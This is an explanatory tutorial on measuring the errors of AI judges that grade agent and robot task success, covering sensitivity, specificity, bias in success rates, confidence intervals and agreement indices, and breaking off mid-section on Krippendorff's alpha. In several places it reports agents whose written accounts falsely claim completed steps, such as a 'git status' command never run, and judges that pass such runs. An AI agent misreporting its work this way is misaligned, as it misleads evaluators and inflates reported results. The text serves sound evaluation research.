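# Calibration, agreement and confidence intervals for AI judges of task success

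## What an AI judge of task success reports, and three questions to ask of it

An AI judge of task success is a language model, or a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text), that reads the record of what an AI agent or a robot did and decides whether it completed its task. Researchers use such judges to score agents on benchmarks, to filter training data and to supply the reward when they train an agent by trial and error. In evaluation, the result is usually a success rate, such as 50% of tasks completed. How accurate that rate is depends on the judge's mistakes, which researchers often don't measure. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) observe in *FailBench*, a test of judges on 2,197 robot attempts, that robot-learning systems typically treat the model's answer as the truth.

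### Why a model does the judging

Some tasks don't need an AI judge because a handwritten test can check whether the agent succeeded. In WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites, each instruction comes with a test that, for example, compares an element of a web page with a reference value (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*).

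*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-using agents, points out that people have written scripts like these for only a handful of curated tasks, and that many tasks in real use have no outcome a script could check. Stored runs are even harder to check this way, because a script that looks for a saved file needs the machine the file would be on, and that machine is usually gone. For robot tasks, *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) notes that it is hard to recover the arrangement of objects from camera pixels, and that the goal itself may be ambiguous.

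People can judge task success, but they are slow. Sun and colleagues spent roughly 800 hours labeling 1,019 runs, or about 47 minutes per run, counting three independent annotators and the later reviews. The model released in *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) judges a robot's attempt in about a quarter of a second and costs around 19 cents per thousand attempts, excluding video preparation. A single robot-learning experiment can produce thousands of attempts, so researchers have good reason to use a model to judge them.

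### What goes in and what comes out

A run is one attempt at a task, together with its record. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a collection of web-agent runs with expert labels, represents the record as a sequence that alternates between what the agent observed and its reasoning and action, ending with the final screen. For a robot, the record is mostly video.

The judge receives the instruction and some part of this record, but how much of the record it receives varies widely. *CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) gave its judges only the instruction and the final screenshot. Sun and colleagues supplied the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions. Chen's robot judge takes ten frames spaced evenly through the attempt, plus the last frame from any extra camera.

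The prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of judges, tells the model to be neutral, look for errors, explain why the run succeeded or failed, and finish with TRUE or FALSE. That last word is the verdict, the judge's decision on whether the run succeeded.

Some judges return a probability of success, either alongside a verdict or instead of one. Someone then has to choose the cut-off that turns the probability into a verdict. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared judges on 292 runs from *AgentRewardBench* with the cut-off at 0.5. One small model, Kev-4B, passed 88% of the successful runs, but only 65% of the runs it passed were successful. The generative judges in the same test were correct in 77% to 89% of their passes, but they passed only 35% to 65% of the successful runs. Lowering the cut-off would make any of these judges pass more runs, both successful and failed.

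### True labels and two error rates

You need true labels to find a judge's errors. The true label of a run is the outcome that the evaluator accepts as correct, based on human review or a scripted check. Human reviewers can disagree about that outcome. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two to four graduate students labelled each phone-agent run. Any two of them gave the same label 88.4% of the time on average, and they settled the rest by discussion. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a dentistry review, explains that testing a model against a human reader of X-rays measures how well the model agrees with the reader. As with a judge of robot videos tested against human labels, that score equals the model's accuracy only if the human is right.

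Runs that have both a true label and a verdict make up the labelled sample. Three quantities come from it:

- Sensitivity is the share of truly successful runs that the judge passes.
- Specificity is the share of truly failed runs that the judge fails.
- Youden's J is sensitivity + specificity − 1.

J is also the pass rate among real successes minus the pass rate among real failures. A perfect judge has J = 1. A judge that passes everything has sensitivity 1 and specificity 0, so its J is 0. A coin flip also has J = 0 in the long run.

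*OSCAR* (2026), a paper on simulating robot video, gives a small example. Its judge scored 100 real clips, 50 successes and 50 failures, and matched the human label on 78. It passed 33 of the successes (sensitivity 0.66) and failed 45 of the failures (specificity 0.90), so J = 0.56. Of the 22 errors, 17 were missed successes, which the 78% agreement rate alone does not show.

The names vary between papers. Sun and colleagues call sensitivity "success recall" and specificity "fail recall". Many papers report balanced accuracy, the average of the two, which equals (1 + J)/2; the best judge in *FailBench* averaged 0.77, or a J of 0.54. Unlike these measures, precision, the share of passes that are correct, depends on how many of the runs succeeded as well as on the judge.

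### A thousand runs and a wrong 50%

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs and truly succeeds on 40% of them. The judge has sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.80, so J = 0.75. In expectation its verdicts fall like this:

| | Truly successful | Truly failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 380 | 120 | 500 |
| Judge fails | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The judge is right on 860 of 1,000 runs, but it reports a success rate of 50% when the true rate is 40%.

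The usual next step is to attach a 95% confidence interval, a range built so that, over many repetitions of the experiment, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. The textbook formula gives

0.50 ± 1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50 / 1,000) = 0.50 ± 0.031,

or 46.9% to 53.1%. The true rate lies well outside. Collecting more data makes this worse, in a sense: with 10,000 runs the interval shrinks to between 49% and 51%, still centred on the wrong number. The formula covers sampling error, the luck of which runs happened to be in the test. It has no term for the judge's bias, and more runs leave that bias where it was. As Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out, the existing recipes for error bars on benchmarks assume that the grader supplies true labels.

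The size of the bias follows from the two error rates. If θ is the true success rate, then

expected pass rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Here the reported rate is 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50. Wrong passes raise the reported rate and wrong fails lower it, so they cancel only when there are equally many of each. For this judge that happens at θ = 0.80. If the judge's error rates stay the same, an agent that truly succeeds 10% of the time would be reported as succeeding 27.5% of the time, and one that succeeds 95% of the time would be reported at about 91%. The same judge therefore overstates the success rates of weak agents and slightly understates those of very strong ones. Given the two error rates, one can solve the formula for θ and recover the 40%.

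### Three questions that are easy to confuse

*Does the judge's confidence match its accuracy?* Confidence is calibrated when probabilities match frequencies, so 80% of the runs that the judge gives an 80% chance of success do succeed. A calibrated judge may still be unable to distinguish successes from failures. For example, a judge that assigns 40% to every run of the agent above is perfectly calibrated, but with a cut-off at 0.5 it would report a success rate of zero. Accuracy doesn't guarantee calibration either. Sumyk and Kosovan found judges with similar accuracy whose stated confidence differed clearly in quality.

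*Do judges agree with each other?* High agreement is reassuring only if the judges make their mistakes on different runs. Sun and colleagues measured agreement among the top judges at about 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 means identical verdicts and 0 means no more agreement than chance. But those judges tended to fail on the same hard runs, and a majority vote of three beat the best single judge by only about a point. In the running example, a second judge that passed the same 500 runs would agree perfectly with the first and be wrong by the same ten points. Their agreement also would not show whether either judge's confidence was calibrated.

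*How uncertain is the success rate computed from the verdicts?* This question is about the whole batch. Suppose someone corrects the 50% properly and gets a trustworthy interval around 40%. They still don't know which 120 of the 500 passes are wrong, so the interval is little help in deciding whether to trust the judge's confidence on run 217. It also doesn't show whether another judge would have passed the same runs.

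Which question matters most depends on the use. For a leaderboard, the success rate has to be accurate and individual errors matter less, but someone filtering runs for training needs the individual verdicts to be correct. The biostatistician Yerushalmy (1947), in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, made the same distinction between mass health surveys that had to count the infected and those that had to find them. He noted that a count can be nearly right because false positives and false negatives partly offset each other; this doesn't help find the infected.

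### Two meanings of "calibration"

The word "calibration" causes trouble in this literature. Its older use in machine learning concerns probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) says the probability a classifier attaches to its answer should reflect how likely the answer is to be correct. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) follows that use in its tests of 14 models.

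Other papers use "calibrated" to mean that they adjusted a judge to human labels, or merely checked it against them. *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (2023) has a model draft and refine the judge's scoring criteria until its scores match those of human experts more closely. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) rescales a judge's scores so that their distribution matches the human one. *OSCAR* describes its check on 100 labelled clips as calibrating the judge, and Lee and colleagues call their labelled sample a "calibration dataset". None of this requires the judge to state a probability, so a paper can call a judge calibrated even if no one checked its confidence. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) uses separate terms for the two meanings, "alignment" and "probabilistic calibration". From here on, "calibrated" refers only to probabilities, and "correction"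 means adjusting a result to human labels.

### Where the methods come from

Most of the statistics come from medicine, where the fallible judge was a person. Yerushalmy used sensitivity and specificity to compare four chest X-ray techniques for finding tuberculosis. Five experts read the films. On the standard technique, one found 50 positives among 1,256 films and another found 100. One reader missed, on his first reading, 22% of the films he called positive on his second. Ranking the techniques made little sense before dealing with this variation in the readings. *Errors and fallibility in radiology* (Lysen, 2023) describes how this report and a follow-up startled the profession by showing that readers differed from one another in about 30% of cases and from their own earlier readings in about 20%. W. J. Youden proposed his index for diagnostic tests in 1950.

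Researchers began using language models as judges in 2023, at first to grade written answers. In March of that year, Du and colleagues trained Flamingo, a vision-language model, on clips with human labels to answer questions like "did the robot successfully do this?" for robots, simulated household agents and videos of people. In 2024, researchers began evaluating web agents with judges that needed only a prompt. *WebVoyager* (2024), which introduced a web agent, used OpenAI's GPT-4V as a judge and gave it the task, the agent's response and the last few screenshots, on the grounds that human evaluation is accurate but doesn't scale. A few months later, Pan and colleagues reported evaluators that matched reference labels on 74.4% to 92.9% of web and phone runs.

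Later checks have been less favorable. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) found that false statements in agents' final responses often misled the *WebVoyager* judge, and suggested that this may have inflated published success rates. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) cites disagreement rates of 20% to 40% between automatic judges and human labels on that benchmark, while the leading agents may differ by only a few points. It recommends human annotation until someone validates a judge more rigorously. Judges have improved since the ones behind those figures. The best of the 27 models that Sun and colleagues tested was right on 89.7% of runs, but on only 69.7% of a deliberately hard subset.

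### The order of work

Raw agreement between judges needs no true labels. Nearly everything else does, so the labelled sample comes first.

1. Label a sample of runs and count the judge's errors in each direction.
2. Measure how far judges agree, and whether they err on the same runs.
3. Obtain a confidence from the judge and test it against outcomes.
4. If the confidence runs too high or too low, rescale it with temperature scaling, which adjusts all the probabilities with a single fitted number.
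5. Combine several judges, if their errors differ enough for that to help.
6. Decide which verdicts to accept and which to send to a person, using conformal prediction, a method that returns the outcomes it cannot rule out for a run.
7. Correct the agent's success rate and put a confidence interval on it.
8. Compare two agents that the same judge has graded.

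## Labelling a sample of runs and measuring one judge's errors

Most of the difficulty in measuring a judge's errors is in choosing which runs to label and deciding what counts as a success. Counting the errors is easy once the runs are labelled.

### Choosing the runs

The labelled runs should come from the agents and tasks that the judge will grade. In *OSCAR*, the GPT-5 judge scored simulator-generated robot videos but was checked on 100 clips of real robots. Its error rates on simulated video could be higher or lower than those measured in the check.

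Runs picked for a benchmark can be unrepresentative in other ways. *CUARewardBench* (2025), the Youtu-Agent Team's test of judges, uses 272 runs by seven agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. It has 139 successes and 133 failures, a sensible split for estimating both error rates. But it leaves out tasks that no agent solved, tasks that nearly every agent solved, and runs of 25 steps or more. A judge's error rates on the remaining runs may not hold for OSWorld as a whole. Drawing a random sample from your own runs avoids this problem.

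A random sample may contain few runs with one of the outcomes. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time, 200 random runs will contain about ten successes, too few to estimate sensitivity. You can find more by using the judge's verdicts to choose runs. *CUA-Universe* (2026), which trains and tests computer-using agents, sampled 30 runs that the judge had accepted and 30 that it had rejected from each of 16 applications, 960 in all. Annotators found that 475 of the 480 accepted runs and 25 of the 480 rejected runs were fully successful.

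It is tempting to divide 475 by 500 and report a sensitivity of 0.95. That would be right only if the judge accepted half of all runs. Let p be the share of all runs that it accepts, a the share of accepted runs that are true successes, and b the share of rejected runs that are true successes. Then

sensitivity = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

With a = 475/480 and b = 25/480, a judge that accepts 30% of all runs has a sensitivity of 0.89. If it accepts only 10%, sensitivity drops to 0.68, because the 5% of rejected runs that succeeded then make up a larger share of all successes. For this reason, *CUA-Universe* weighted its sample by the true acceptance rate before computing overall agreement.

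The runs used to test a judge should be different from those used to write its prompt. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long desktop runs, set aside 162 of its 1,373 items for developing prompts. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits set for a task, first checked its judge on a public dataset that had been available while the judge was in development. Its researchers then labelled a second, blinded sample of 100 runs from their own experiments.

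### Labelling them

Before anyone labels a run, write down what counts as success. Reasonable people differ on this more than one might expect:

- An agent gives the right answer from memory without looking it up. Sun and colleagues count this as a failure.
- An agent finishes the task but changes something else that the user will have to repair. *CUARewardBench* counts this as a failure too, though extra clicks that do no harm are fine.
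- An agent does most of the task. *CUA-Universe* has a separate label for partial success, and groups it with failure when it computes agreement.

The judge's prompt should include the same rule. Otherwise some of the judge's apparent errors will be cases where it correctly applied a different definition. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents that work with images and software tools, gave its annotators the judge's prompt, the completion criteria and the record of what changed in the database. The annotators and the judge therefore answered the same question from the same evidence.

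Annotators should not see the judge's verdict. It usually comes with an explanation, and a tired annotator who reads a fluent one may simply agree, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is. The annotators in *CUA-Universe* and those of Ma and colleagues all worked blind.

Two annotators per run are enough to reveal disagreement, and a third can settle it. Disagreement is common. In Sun and colleagues' first round of labelling, any two annotators gave the same label 83.3% of the time. Ma and colleagues got 89.3% agreement from three people with experience in building such agents. Some disagreement arises because people apply different thresholds, and a written rule helps most with that kind. In *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025), people compared two web agents on the same task and chose a winner or a tie. They agreed on 57.6% of choices, but on 83% once the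 researchers removed the ties.

When annotators disagree, the label is usually settled by majority vote or by senior review. Ma and colleagues took the majority of three annotators. Sun and colleagues sent every split run to two senior reviewers, who looked at it together and could overrule the majority. Annotators also had to write down their reasons for the reviewers to examine. Of 1,128 runs, the three annotators agreed on 75%, and the other 282 went to review. The reviewers discarded 109 runs with quality problems, leaving 1,019. When they later re-examined 373 candidates for a harder subset, they found 18 wrong labels.

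Discarding confusing runs makes the sample easier than the runs the judge will assess in use. Lù and colleagues excluded 327 of 850 candidate successes because reviewers could not resolve concerns about them, so the remaining successes are probably clearer than usual.

It is better to keep contested runs in the sample and mark them, because a judge's errors can be concentrated there. In *ScopeBench*, the judge looks for violations, and five annotators labelled 100 runs. By majority label, 26 runs contained no violation, and the judge cleared 17 of them (65%). It cleared 10 of the 11 runs that all five annotators had cleared, but 7 of the 15 in which one or two annotators had seen a violation. Eight of the judge's nine false alarms were therefore on runs that divided the annotators. If you keep each annotator's label, you can report error rates for all runs and for the unanimous ones. The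 rates for all runs are the right ones for correcting a success rate, since the evaluation still includes contested runs.

### Human labels or scripted checks

Where a task comes with a scripted check, the script can supply true labels with little extra work, but scripts also make mistakes. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) points out that OSWorld's checks depend on the final state and ignore how the agent got there. *CUARewardBench* used human labels even though it had those scripts. Scripts can also reject good work that their author did not foresee. Lù and colleagues mention a valid spreadsheet with its records in a different order, and a logo that meets the request without matching a reference image pixel for pixel.

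Sun and colleagues compared judges with the scripts of three existing benchmarks. The best judges reached nearly 90% agreement on phone tasks but disagreed with about a quarter of the scripts' verdicts on desktop tasks. Across eight judges on OSWorld, 88% of the disagreements were runs that the judge passed and the script failed. Either lenient judges or overly strict scripts would produce this pattern. Sun and colleagues mostly attribute it to the judges, which fits their results with human labels. They say the judges' real accuracy is probably somewhat higher than these figures because the scripts are imperfect.

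When a label is wrong, a judge's correct verdict is counted as an error. Suppose 100 runs succeed and 100 fail, and a script wrongly labels ten of the successes as failures. A perfect judge passes those ten, so it fails only 100 of the 110 runs that the script labelled as failures. Its specificity appears to be 0.91 instead of 1.

A popular shortcut is to have people review only the runs where the script and the judge disagree. With two possible outcomes, any label that changes in the review changes to match the judge, so measured agreement can only go up. The review also misses every run where both are wrong. People checking the scripts should review a random sample of all the labels instead.

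### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Accuracy, the share of runs judged correctly, depends on how many runs succeeded. If an agent fails 90% of its tasks, a judge that marks every run as a failure is 90% accurate, even though it ignores what happened in the runs.

In Sun and colleagues' study, the judges GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same accuracy, 83.9% and 83.3%. The table applies their measured error rates to an agent that truly succeeds 10% of the time.

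| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Always "fail" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.730 | 0.955 | 0 |
| Specificity | 0.922 | 0.740 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.826 | 0.848 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy on this agent's runs | 90% | 76% | 90% |
| Success rate it would report | 14% | 33% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 has the same accuracy as the judge that marks every run as failed. Balanced accuracy corrects this by giving any judge that always returns the same answer a score of 0.5, whatever the mix of successful and failed runs. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* reports both measures, but they are close in that paper because about half of its runs (492 of 931) succeeded.

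Balanced accuracy can also be misleading. It ranks Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly ahead, yet using that judge would give a success rate more than three times the true rate. Balanced accuracy weights sensitivity and specificity equally, but this agent has nine failures for every success, so specificity affects the reported rate far more. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately, with the counts behind them, lets readers calculate the other measures for their own mix of runs.

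### *OSReward*: 27 judges on 1,019 runs

*OSReward*, from July 2026, is the largest comparison of judges on computer-use tasks. People wrote and cross-checked about 800 instructions for websites, Android phones, Ubuntu and Windows. Agents built on four families of models attempted them, and an automatic filter removed runs in which the environment broke down. In the final set, 440 runs were labelled as successes and 579 as failures. All 27 judges received the same prompt and records of the runs in the same format.

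Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge at 89.7%, with a sensitivity of 0.911 and a specificity of 0.889. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were 0.2 points behind, and Opus 4.6 had the highest balanced accuracy, so the order of these three means little. The weakest judge, Qwen3-VL-30B, passed 99.8% of the successes but caught only 46% of the failures.

The hard subset has 284 runs, mostly ones that had split the annotators. Many are failures whose records look like those of completed tasks. Opus 4.8's accuracy fell to 69.7% on this subset. Since 70% of these runs are failures, a judge that always answered "fail" would score about the same. Opus 4.8 still distinguished successes from failures better than that constant answer, with balanced accuracy of 69.7% against 50%. The average judge got 52% of the hard runs right, and Qwen3-VL-30B caught 1.5% of the failures.

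The researchers chose these runs for their difficulty, so 69.7% is not the figure to expect in ordinary use. The subset shows that a model's sensitivity and specificity as a judge fall as the runs get harder, so the same judge will mistake more failures for successes when an agent's failures look more convincing.

Across all judges, wrong passes outnumbered wrong fails by three to one, and by about two to one among the strongest judges. The sample contains more failures than successes, which explains only a little of that gap. The typical error was accepting an unfinished task. Sun and colleagues call this the leading error of every judge, but their figures suggest exceptions. GPT-5.2's error rates, for example, imply about 119 wrong fails and 45 wrong passes.

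Why are most judges lenient? The researchers changed the judges' input one piece at a time:

| Change to the input | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Different choice of screenshots | Under half a point | 5–7% |
| Agent's stated reasoning removed, actions kept | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| All the agent's text removed, reasoning and actions | −7.2 points | 22.7% |

Varying the number of final screenshots given to the judge from one to sixteen changed accuracy by only two or three points, with no trend. The choice of screenshots changed 5–7% of verdicts, about as many as change when the same judge is run twice. The text, which the agent wrote, matters much more. In one failed run, the agent's account mentioned a required "git status" command that never appeared in the terminal. Judges that rely on the agent's account will pass such runs.

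This is good evidence that judges rely on the text, and somewhat weaker evidence that the text makes them lenient. Removing the text made judges less accurate overall, because most of what agents write is true and useful. A direct test would change only the closing claim. Still, the explanation fits the earlier finding that false final responses misled the *WebVoyager* judge. It also fits a small result from Anupam and colleagues, on 25 pairs of web runs. GPT-4o matched the human choice 79% of the time when it read the text alone, 68% when it also received screen recordings, and 48% with only the recordings. GPT-4o is an old model now, but its dependence on text looks much like that of the other judges.

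### The direction of error changes with the setting

Judges are not always lenient, so marking every reported success rate down a little would not reliably correct for their errors. *OSCAR*'s judge, GPT-5, mostly erred by missing real successes. On computer-use runs, the same model's errors were almost perfectly balanced between leniency and strictness.

| Judge | Runs | Sensitivity | Specificity |
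|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Computer use (Sun and colleagues) | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5 | Robot video (*OSCAR*) | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | Computer use (Sun and colleagues) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | Tool use with images (Ma and colleagues) | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | Computer use (Sun and colleagues) | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | Tool use with images (Ma and colleagues) | 0.93 | 0.82 |

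Two things may explain why the judge was strict on robot video. It saw 32 frames and the instruction, with no text in which a robot could claim to have finished. The prompt also allowed a pass "only if the task is fully completed", whereas in some of the disagreements that *OSCAR* describes, a human evaluator had credited a partial attempt. No one has tested which of these mattered.

Ma and colleagues ran four judges on the same 100 runs, 20 from each of five agent set-ups. Human labellers passed 44 of the runs. Claude 4.5 Sonnet agreed with the human label on 86 runs and Qwen 3.5-397B on 87, so their accuracy was nearly equal, but Sonnet passed 34 runs and Qwen passed 51. GPT-5.4 passed 28. The researchers chose Sonnet as their judge because it rarely passed a failed run. It passed 2 of the 56 failures and missed 12 of the 44 successes.

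They conclude that their published success rates should be read as lower bounds. With these error rates, that holds for most agents but not for very weak ones. Wrong passes and wrong fails cancel at a true success rate of about 12%, and below that even this strict judge overstates the success rate. The weakest agent in their results has a reported rate of 11.6%, close to that point.

### Long runs, and judges that can search the record

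Longer runs are harder to judge. When Sun and colleagues tested judges on OSWorld, agreement with the scripts fell from 76% to 57% on runs of more than 16 steps, and the rate of wrong passes rose from 20% to 37%. The judges saw the last five screenshots, which often don't show whether every part of a long task was done.

In October 2026, Lù and colleagues used much longer runs, with a median of 121 steps. To create failures, they had a person write two instructions that differ in one detail and record a correct attempt at each. Each recording is a success under its own instruction and a failure under the other. In one 115-step recording, the person draws a pentagon where the swapped instruction asks for a triangle, and everything after that step looks fine. Reviewers also checked the swapped pairs, and the resulting set has 523 successes and 850 failures.

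Some judges received every action and every screenshot, with the screenshots reduced in size, in a single request. Others worked as coding agents that opened the files, searched the list of actions and chose which screenshots to look at. As a coding agent, GPT-5.5 viewed about 12 screenshots and cost around 40 cents per run.

On the 528 hardest items, the main results were:

| Judge | How it read the run | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
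|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | With tools | 0.718 | 0.900 | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 0.564 | 0.807 | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With tools | 0.767 | 0.754 | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | With tools | 0.753 | 0.654 | 70.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | All at once | 0.938 | 0.615 | 77.6% |

Tools raised GPT-5.5's score by 12 points and lowered Qwen's by 7. The software around the model also matters. Qwen scored 71.6% in one coding tool, Codex, but 51.2% in another, OpenHands, barely better than guessing. A labelled sample therefore tests a whole set-up: the model, prompt, input and any tools. If one of those changes, the old error rates may no longer apply.

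These recordings contain actions but no commentary from an agent, so a judge can't be misled by a false claim of success. GPT-5.5 was strict here, though it had been slightly lenient on *OSReward*. Screenshots also mattered more. In a separate test, a judge given the instruction and the actions but no screenshots reached a balanced accuracy of only 57.7%. Given only the instruction and the final screenshot, it was at chance. Sumyk and Kosovan gave their judges this same input, which on long runs like these leaves out the step where the run went wrong.

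The hard items overstate the problem for everyday evaluation. Lù and colleagues selected them by running three other models and keeping the items those models often got wrong. On the remaining 683 items, GPT-5.5 with tools reached 92.6%. The benchmark's failures are also all near misses by competent people, whereas agents often fail in cruder ways, such as crashing or getting stuck in loops.

The newest judges in either study date from the first half of 2026. Later models may well be more accurate, but earlier models are a poor guide to whether they will be too strict or too lenient. In *OSReward*, GPT-5 was balanced, GPT-5.2 was strict and GPT-5.4 was balanced again.

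### How precise the error rates are

Sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a sample, so they need margins of error too. Only the successful runs count towards sensitivity, and only the failed ones towards specificity. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, a sample of 250 runs will contain only about 50 failures for estimating specificity.

Suppose the judge correctly fails 40 of those 50, an observed specificity of 0.80. The Wilson interval is a good choice for proportions from small samples. With observed share q, n runs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

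(q + z²/2n ± z × √(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Here z²/n = 0.0768, and the square root is √(0.0032 + 0.00038) = 0.0599. That gives

(0.8384 ± 0.1173) / 1.0768, or 0.67 to 0.89.

The textbook formula would give a similar interval, 0.69 to 0.91, but it does worse near 0 and 1. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caught 54 of the 56 failures in Ma and colleagues' sample. For that specificity, the textbook formula gives an interval of 0.92 to 1.01, even though specificity cannot exceed 1. Wilson's gives 0.88 to 0.99.

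The interval narrows slowly as failed runs are added:

| Failed runs | Wilson interval at observed specificity 0.80 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| 200 | 0.74 to 0.85 |
| 500 | 0.76 to 0.83 |

*OSCAR* had 50 successful and 50 failed runs. The judge's specificity was 0.90, with a confidence interval of 0.79 to 0.96, and its sensitivity was 0.66, with an interval of 0.52 to 0.78. Even with so few runs, it is fairly clear that the judge is strict, but not how strict it is.

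The formula also assumes the runs are independent. Ten attempts at the same task tend to fail in the same way and lead to the same judging errors, so they provide less information than one attempt at each of ten tasks. If you can label only 50 failed runs, it is better to take them from as many tasks as possible.

A specificity range of 0.67 to 0.89 leaves a wide range of possible success rates. The judge from the earlier example has a sensitivity of 0.95 and passed 50% of 1,000 runs. If its specificity is 0.67, the agent's true success rate is about 27%. If it is 0.89, the true rate is about 46%. Labelling more failed runs would narrow that range. At the 47 minutes per run that Sun and colleagues needed, going from 50 to 200 failed runs takes about 118 hours, plus the time spent labelling the successes found along the way.

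## Measuring how far judges agree

Two AI judges can grade the same 10,000 runs overnight, and we can then count how often their verdicts match. This doesn't require true labels, but the count is easy to misread.

### A judge's agreement with itself

Before comparing two judges, it helps to know how often each one repeats its own verdicts. Sun and colleagues normally ran their judges with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word. They then re-ran several judges on the same inputs at a temperature of 0.7, which lets the model sometimes pick less likely words. Between 6% and 9% of the verdicts flipped, and GPT-5.5's flipped least often.

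Overall accuracy hardly changed, so about as many verdicts must have switched from wrong to right as from right to wrong. This noise barely affects a success rate measured over a thousand runs, but if the verdicts are used as training labels, roughly one label in thirteen depends on chance.

Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the noise but may not remove it. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models that compare two written answers and choose the better one. The researchers re-ran 17 of them three to five times at temperature 0 on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with human preferences. On a scale where 1 means identical choices every time and 0 means agreement no better than chance, the judges scored between 0.89 and 0.99.

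The most repeatable judge, Qwen 3 8B, was also the most affected by the order of the answers. Its position bias was 0.19, where 0 means order has no effect and 0.5 means order alone determines the choice. Its repeatability score was nearly perfect because it made the same biased choice each time.

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that removing information from a judge's prompt lowered its correlation with human scores but barely changed its repeatability. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, five times. With the full prompt, repeatability was 0.91 and the correlation with human scores was 0.67. Without the scoring criteria and the reference answer, repeatability was 0.90 and the correlation was 0.49.

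Repeatability is still worth measuring because it gives a baseline for comparing judges. If two judges disagree on 8% of runs, they disagree no more than a single judge in Sun and colleagues' study disagreed with itself when it was re-run.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of runs on which two judges give the same verdict. Some of that agreement would occur even if the judges ignored the runs. Two judges that each pass half the runs at random will match half the time.

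Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let p_o be the raw agreement, and let a and b be the shares of runs that the two judges pass. The agreement expected by chance is

p_e = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b),

and kappa is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

The numerator is how far the judges' agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. Kappa is 1 when all verdicts match, 0 when the judges agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. For a judge that passes half the runs, the flip rates of 6% to 9% correspond to a kappa of 0.88 to 0.82 between its repeated verdicts on the same runs.

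Kappa depends heavily on how many runs the judges pass. Here are two pairs of judges on 1,000 runs, both with 85% raw agreement:

| | Both judges pass half | Both judges pass 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the run | 425 | 825 |
| Only the first passes it | 75 | 75 |
| Only the second passes it | 75 | 75 |
| Both fail the run | 425 | 25 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
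| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.17 |

In the second column, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.03 / 0.18 = 0.17. When one verdict is much more common than the other, kappa can be low even though the judges rarely disagree. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem.

The 0.17 reflects real disagreement about which runs failed, not a fault in the formula. In the second pair, the first judge marks 100 runs as failed, and the second judge agrees on only 25 of them. In the first pair, the second judge agrees on 425 of the first judge's 500. The second pair is therefore not much help in identifying which runs failed.

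Other corrections for chance give different results. Under Gwet's AC1, chance agreement is low when one verdict dominates, and the second pair scores 0.82. Agreement on the same verdicts can therefore look excellent or poor depending on the index. Publishing the four counts lets readers compute whichever index they prefer.

A large gap between raw agreement and kappa can also arise when the two are calculated on different sets of comparisons. When Norman and colleagues compared their judges' choices with human labels on MT-Bench, raw agreement was 79% to 85%, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three possible labels: first answer, second answer or tie. But with chance agreement at one third, raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of 0.78. More likely, their raw figure leaves out comparisons that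 people called ties, while kappa appears to include them.

Their results on RewardBench, which has two equally common labels, are closer to what the formula predicts. The best judge had 95.6% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.90, compared with a predicted 0.91.

### Krippendorff's alpha for several judges

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges that have both graded every run. With five judges, you can compute it for each of the ten pairs, which helps you spot a judge that disagrees with the others. Fleiss' kappa gives a single figure for several judges, provided every run has the same number of verdicts.

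Krippendorff's alpha also works when some verdicts are missing, and when judges give ratings instead of pass or fail. It compares disagreement rather than agreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

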